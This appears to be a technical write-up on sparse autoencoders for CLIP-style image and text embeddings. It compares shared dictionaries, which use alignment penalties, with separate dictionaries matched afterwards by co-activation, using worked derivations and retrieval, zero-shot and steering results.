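The group-sparse and Iso-Energy penalties both push a photograph and its caption to activate the same latents. Each latent in those dictionaries has only one decoder direction, so sharing it works best if a concept such as "baseball" has the same direction in image and text embeddings. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue that the directions often differ, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They instead learn a separate dictionary for each modality, then match the latents that represent the same concept.

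### Measuring the two directions

Lee and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on embeddings of COCO photographs and another on embeddings of their captions. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time. They did this for CLIP and three similar models (MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2).

The latents in the two dictionaries are numbered independently, so the researchers used co-activation to match them. For each pair of image and text latents, they calculated the correlation between the two activations over all matching photographs and captions. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the latents' decoder directions.

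In CLIP, one image latent and one text latent both respond to baseball. Their correlation is 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions is 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For a pair that responds to policemen, the distance is 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees. In all four models, strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer together than weakly correlated ones. But even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near a distance of zero, and larger versions of the models gave the same result.

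Some of this distance may be training noise, because two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ. When Papadimitriou and colleagues repeated their runs on SigLIP2, only the most used latents stayed nearly the same. If CLIP is similar, noise would explain little of a distance of 0.42 for a common concept but could explain most of that distance for a rare one. One could check this by training two dictionaries on the same photographs, pairing their latents by co-activation, and measuring the distances in the same way.

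Lee and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies heterogeneity in at least one concept. The proof assumes that a photograph and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, so any difference between their embeddings has to come from the directions. But real captions leave things out, such as the grass in a photograph, so the two embeddings will differ even if every concept has a single direction. A constant offset between images and text would also create a gap without giving any concept two directions. The measurements are therefore better evidence of heterogeneity than the proof.

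One possible cause they suggest is contrastive training, which rewards high similarity between matching embeddings. A concept that is often active contributes more to that similarity, so training should align its two directions more closely than those of a rare concept. This predicts larger distances for rare concepts, but training noise is also greatest for those concepts.

### What a shared latent costs

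If the directions differ, a shared latent can't match both. We can see how much error this causes in a model with one concept. An image that contains the concept with strength z has the embedding zφ, and the matching text has the embedding zψ, where the directions φ and ψ are unit vectors. Their dot product ρ is 0.58 in the baseball example.

A dictionary with two latents can use one for φ and the other for ψ, with zero reconstruction error. Lee and colleagues show that the same holds for many sparse concepts. If the dictionary has room for every image direction and every text direction, reconstruction alone favors giving them separate latents. This is one explanation for the modality split.

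If the image and the text have to share a latent, its best direction is their average, rescaled to length 1:

w = (φ + ψ) / ‖φ + ψ‖

The dot product of w with φ is √((1 + ρ)/2), and the same is true for ψ. For baseball this is √0.79, or about 0.89. The latent's activation is therefore 0.89z, and the decoder rebuilds the image embedding as 0.89z times w. The squared error is

z² × (1 − (1 + ρ)/2) = z² × (1 − ρ)/2

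With ρ = 0.58, this is 0.21z². The average loss over many inputs is 0.21 times the mean squared activation, both for images and for text.

A penalty can make this loss worthwhile. Lee and colleagues write the Iso-Energy penalty as a reward of λ times the product of the image and text activations, summed over the latents. In units of the mean squared activation, separate latents have no reconstruction error and no reward. A shared latent has an error of 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 and a reward of 0.89 × 0.89 × λ, or 0.79λ. Sharing is better when 0.79λ exceeds 0.42, which means λ must exceed 0.53. The general threshold is 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The best dictionary keeps the two directions unchanged below this threshold and replaces both with their average above it.

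When z is always 1, the group-sparse loss is 2λ with separate latents and 0.42 + 1.26λ with a shared latent, so sharing gives the lower loss above λ = 0.57. Above λ = 1.26, the loss is lowest with all the latents switched off, which leaves a total error of 2, so a penalty that is too strong removes the concept it was meant to align.

These thresholds don't translate into settings for a real autoencoder. Dhimoïla and colleagues use a weight of about 0.0001, but they also rescale each input's latent vector to length 1, which changes what the weight means.

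Making the dictionary smaller does not reliably force images and text to share latents either. When there are fewer latents than directions, the best dictionary tends to merge nearby directions, whatever they mean. If the text directions for "baseball" and "softball" are 30 degrees apart, and the text and image directions for "baseball" are 55 degrees apart, the text latents for the two sports may merge first.

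### Where the trade-off stops

The calculation assumes that the encoder and decoder share weights and that only one latent is active at a time. For the penalties, it also assumes that there is only one concept. Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, use separate weights and allow many active latents.

Allowing a second active latent changes the result completely. The two baseball directions can be written as

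φ = 0.89w + 0.46d

ψ = 0.89w − 0.46d

where d has length 1 and is perpendicular to w. A dictionary with the directions w, d and −d rebuilds both embeddings perfectly, and the photograph and the caption share the latent for w. Kaushik and colleagues use a similar step in their proof about split dictionaries, keeping the image direction and adding a latent for the part of the text direction that it doesn't cover.

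So different directions alone don't prevent a dictionary from sharing latents between images and text and reconstructing both well, but sharing then makes the code less sparse. How much less depends on the remainders. If d is nearly the same for baseball, policemen and every other concept, one extra latent for images and one for text will be enough for the whole dictionary. If each concept has its own remainder, a photograph with ten shared concepts may need ten extra active latents. Comparing d across many matched pairs would help to show which case holds.

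VL-SAE avoids the calculated error in a different way, by using a separate decoder for each modality. Its encoder could read both embeddings along w and get 0.89z each time. The image decoder could then write φ and the text decoder ψ, each scaled up by 1/0.89, with no error. SAVERA could do the same, because it also has a shared encoder and separate decoders. The derivation applies only when one latent has to write the same direction for both modalities.

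The loss from sharing can also be small in practice, as it was for Dhimoïla and colleagues' dictionaries with the Iso-Energy penalty. Their figures are averages over whole dictionaries, in which many latents may not have merged, so they are consistent with a 21 percent loss for one merged pair.

### Matching after training

Lee and colleagues' method trains the two autoencoders separately, computes the correlation matrix, and renumbers the text latents so that matched latents have the same number. Each latent keeps its encoder and decoder weights, so the renumbering cannot change the directions or affect reconstruction.

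The partners come from the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. Suppose that the correlations between two image latents and two text latents are as follows:

| | Text: "baseball" | Text: "player" |
|---|---|---|
| Image: baseball players | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Image: baseball stadiums | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Picking the highest score first would match the image latent for players with "baseball" and leave the stadium latent with "player", for a total of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm matches players with "player" and stadiums with "baseball", for a total of 1.2. This assignment is sensible, but it gives stadiums and baseball the same number in the list although they are different concepts.

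Lee and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 1,024 shared concepts and another 512 specific to each modality. When each shared concept's directions in the two modalities were close but not identical, a single shared autoencoder tended to merge them and reconstructed the data less well than two separate autoencoders, even though it had 8,192 latents for 3,072 directions. They note that dead latents can reduce a dictionary's usable size. When the two directions were identical, the shared autoencoder did better than the separate ones.

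They then set the distance to 0.5, close to what they had measured in real models, and compared matching with the two penalties. A stronger Iso-Energy penalty aligned the latents better but recovered the true directions less accurately. Too strong a group-sparse penalty made both alignment and recovery worse, as the calculation predicts. Matching did better than either penalty on both measures. But in this data a shared concept has exactly the same strength in the image and the text, so co-activation identifies partners far more reliably than it would with real captions.

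The main test on real data used dictionaries trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of 2.8 million images and their captions, with 32 active latents. The two separate dictionaries together had as many parameters as the shared one. The retrieval test used COCO and measured Recall@1, the percentage of searches in which the top result is correct. The zero-shot classification test used ImageNet.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | Zero-shot accuracy |
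|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

The two dictionaries are useless for comparing images with text until they are matched, after which they are more than twice as good at retrieval as the best shared dictionary. The group-sparse loss gives slightly higher zero-shot accuracy than matching.

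The reconstruction errors only partly fit the theory. The plain shared dictionary reconstructs almost as well as two separate ones, which is expected if it has mostly split into an image half and a text half. The group-sparse loss raises the error by about a sixth, but merged directions may not be the only reason. Like the older sparsity penalty, this loss also rewards smaller activations, so some of the extra error could come from latents that are too weak rather than ones that point the wrong way.

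The versions of earlier methods used in the comparison also differ somewhat from the originals. Lee and colleagues added the Iso-Energy penalty to a Top-K autoencoder, but Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for matching pursuit. Lee and colleagues describe the group-sparse baseline as the extra loss alone, while Kaushik and colleagues' full method also hides random latents during training.

All of these dictionaries lose most of CLIP's accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't report scores for the original embeddings, but Kaushik and colleagues report that a closely related version, CLIP ViT-B/16, classifies 68.6 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Compared with that score, the matched latents keep a little over a third of the accuracy. The limit of 32 active latents accounts for some of the loss, and wrong or missing partners probably account for more.

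### When the advantage shrinks

The lead in retrieval depends on the model. In this table, "best shared" is the highest score among the three shared dictionaries.

| Model | Image-to-text Recall@1: best shared | Matched | Zero-shot accuracy: best shared | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 7.1 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 34.3 | 29.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
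| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 53.9 | 42.4 |

On the largest OpenCLIP model, the retrieval scores are practically equal, since the matched score varied by about two points between runs. On both large models, even the plain shared dictionary classifies ImageNet better than the matched one (38.9 against 35.9 percent for CLIP, and 50.9 against 42.4 for OpenCLIP). This may be because larger models leave less for matching to repair. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' dictionaries for larger models, shared latents already carried most of the image-text alignment without any penalty.

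When Lee and colleagues raised the number of latents active on each input from 32 to 64, every shared dictionary improved at image-to-text retrieval, but the score for the two matched dictionaries fell from 16.0 to 11.2, slightly below the group-sparse loss at 11.8. Their zero-shot accuracy fell from 25.1 to 19.3 percent, while the group-sparse loss reached 33.0 percent. The separate dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings better with 64 active latents, so the problem must be how well their latents correspond. When more latents are active, more of them may be active together by chance or because they represent related things.

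Steering gives more direct evidence about individual pairs. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, Lee and colleagues found the text latent whose average activation rose most when captions mentioned the object. They then added the direction of its matched image latent to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. If the match is right, the photographs nearest to the changed embedding should contain the object. The matched dictionaries did better on this test than the shared ones. The text latents were chosen from captions alone, so the result supports the matches for these objects. But COCO's categories are mostly common things such as dogs and buses, for which co-activation is most reliable.

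### What co-activation can miss

Matching needs a large collection of images with captions, as do the two penalties, which would be a problem in fields where few captions exist. It may be possible to match without captions. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) aligns whole embeddings from separate vision and language encoders without paired examples, using a collection of encoders rather than one of each. On average, fewer than 1 percent of the candidates were closer than the true match for one new vision encoder, DINOv2-S, compared with 18 percent for one version of MAE. Such a method could supply approximate pairs for computing correlations between latents, though errors in the pairs would add errors to the matching.

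The one-to-one rule is harder to defend. Dictionaries split concepts to different degrees, so the image dictionary might have latents for puppies, black dogs and running dogs while the text dictionary has only "dog". The rule can match only one of these image latents with "dog", and it matches the others with whatever text latents remain, which may be unrelated. It also gives partners to latents that shouldn't have any, such as one for the texture of grass or one for "perhaps". Leaving out pairs with low correlations would avoid some of these matches, and using the bridge score would avoid others because it can link one latent to several. With either change, the result would no longer be a simple list in which every number has one image latent and one text latent.

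A high correlation also doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning. Suppose that ten of 1,000 captioned photographs show baseball games. An image latent for baseball gloves is active only on those ten, and a text latent for "batter" is active only on seven of their captions. If each activation is either 0 or 1, the correlation is about 0.84, although gloves and batters are different concepts. Now suppose that 300 of the photographs show grass, but only 30 of their captions mention it. An image latent and a text latent that both represent grass perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.27.

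Lee and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation may be less accurate when images and text correspond only loosely. This affects their measurement of directions as well as their remedy. If one of two correlated latents represents gloves and the other represents batters, the distance between them is between two concepts and isn't evidence that one concept has two directions. A threshold of 0.8 wouldn't remove such pairs.

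Liao and colleagues compare written descriptions of the images and texts, a check that doesn't depend on co-activation. Applying it to Lee and colleagues' pairs would show how many have the same meaning, and whether the directions of those pairs still differ.

### One concept or two?

If a pair passes this check and both latents do represent baseball, the pair is much like a single latent in VL-SAE, which has one number and two decoder directions. The main difference is that VL-SAE's shared encoder pairs the directions during training, while Lee and colleagues match the latents afterwards. One could call the result one concept that the model represents in two ways, or two concepts that usually occur together.

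Another description uses one shared feature plus a remainder for each modality, as in the directions w and d. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives an example in which a photograph of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate latents for their own modality and then converge on a shared latent for "zebra". The two descriptions can produce exactly the same embeddings, so we cannot choose between them by comparing reconstructions.

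CLIP compares embeddings by their dot product. If both baseball latents have an activation of 1, they contribute 0.58 to it. The shared parts add 0.89², or 0.79, and the opposite remainders subtract 0.46², or 0.21. Only the shared part helps match the photograph with the caption. This fits Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that removing latents for a single modality doesn't hurt matching. They also found that a few of the strongest of these latents act as general markers of a modality, which suggests that some of the remainder is common to many concepts.

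But the remainder can't always be a general marker of images or text, because many of Papadimitriou and colleagues' single-modality latents have directions that barely distinguish the two. An image latent and a text latent could both be nearly perpendicular to the difference between images and text and still be 55 degrees apart. Their remainders would then be specific to the concept, and a shared dictionary would need extra latents to represent them.

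One shared concept may be enough to explain how CLIP matches a photograph of a baseball with its caption, but it leaves out information in the image direction that matters for reconstructing or steering the photograph's embedding. In a generative model, later layers could use the component along w and respond to pictures and words alike, or use the component along φ and respond much more weakly to words. Lee and colleagues tested only contrastive models and leave models such as LLaVA to future work. In such a model, one could add either the text direction or the image direction for baseball to a picture's activations and see whether both change the model's answers in the same way.
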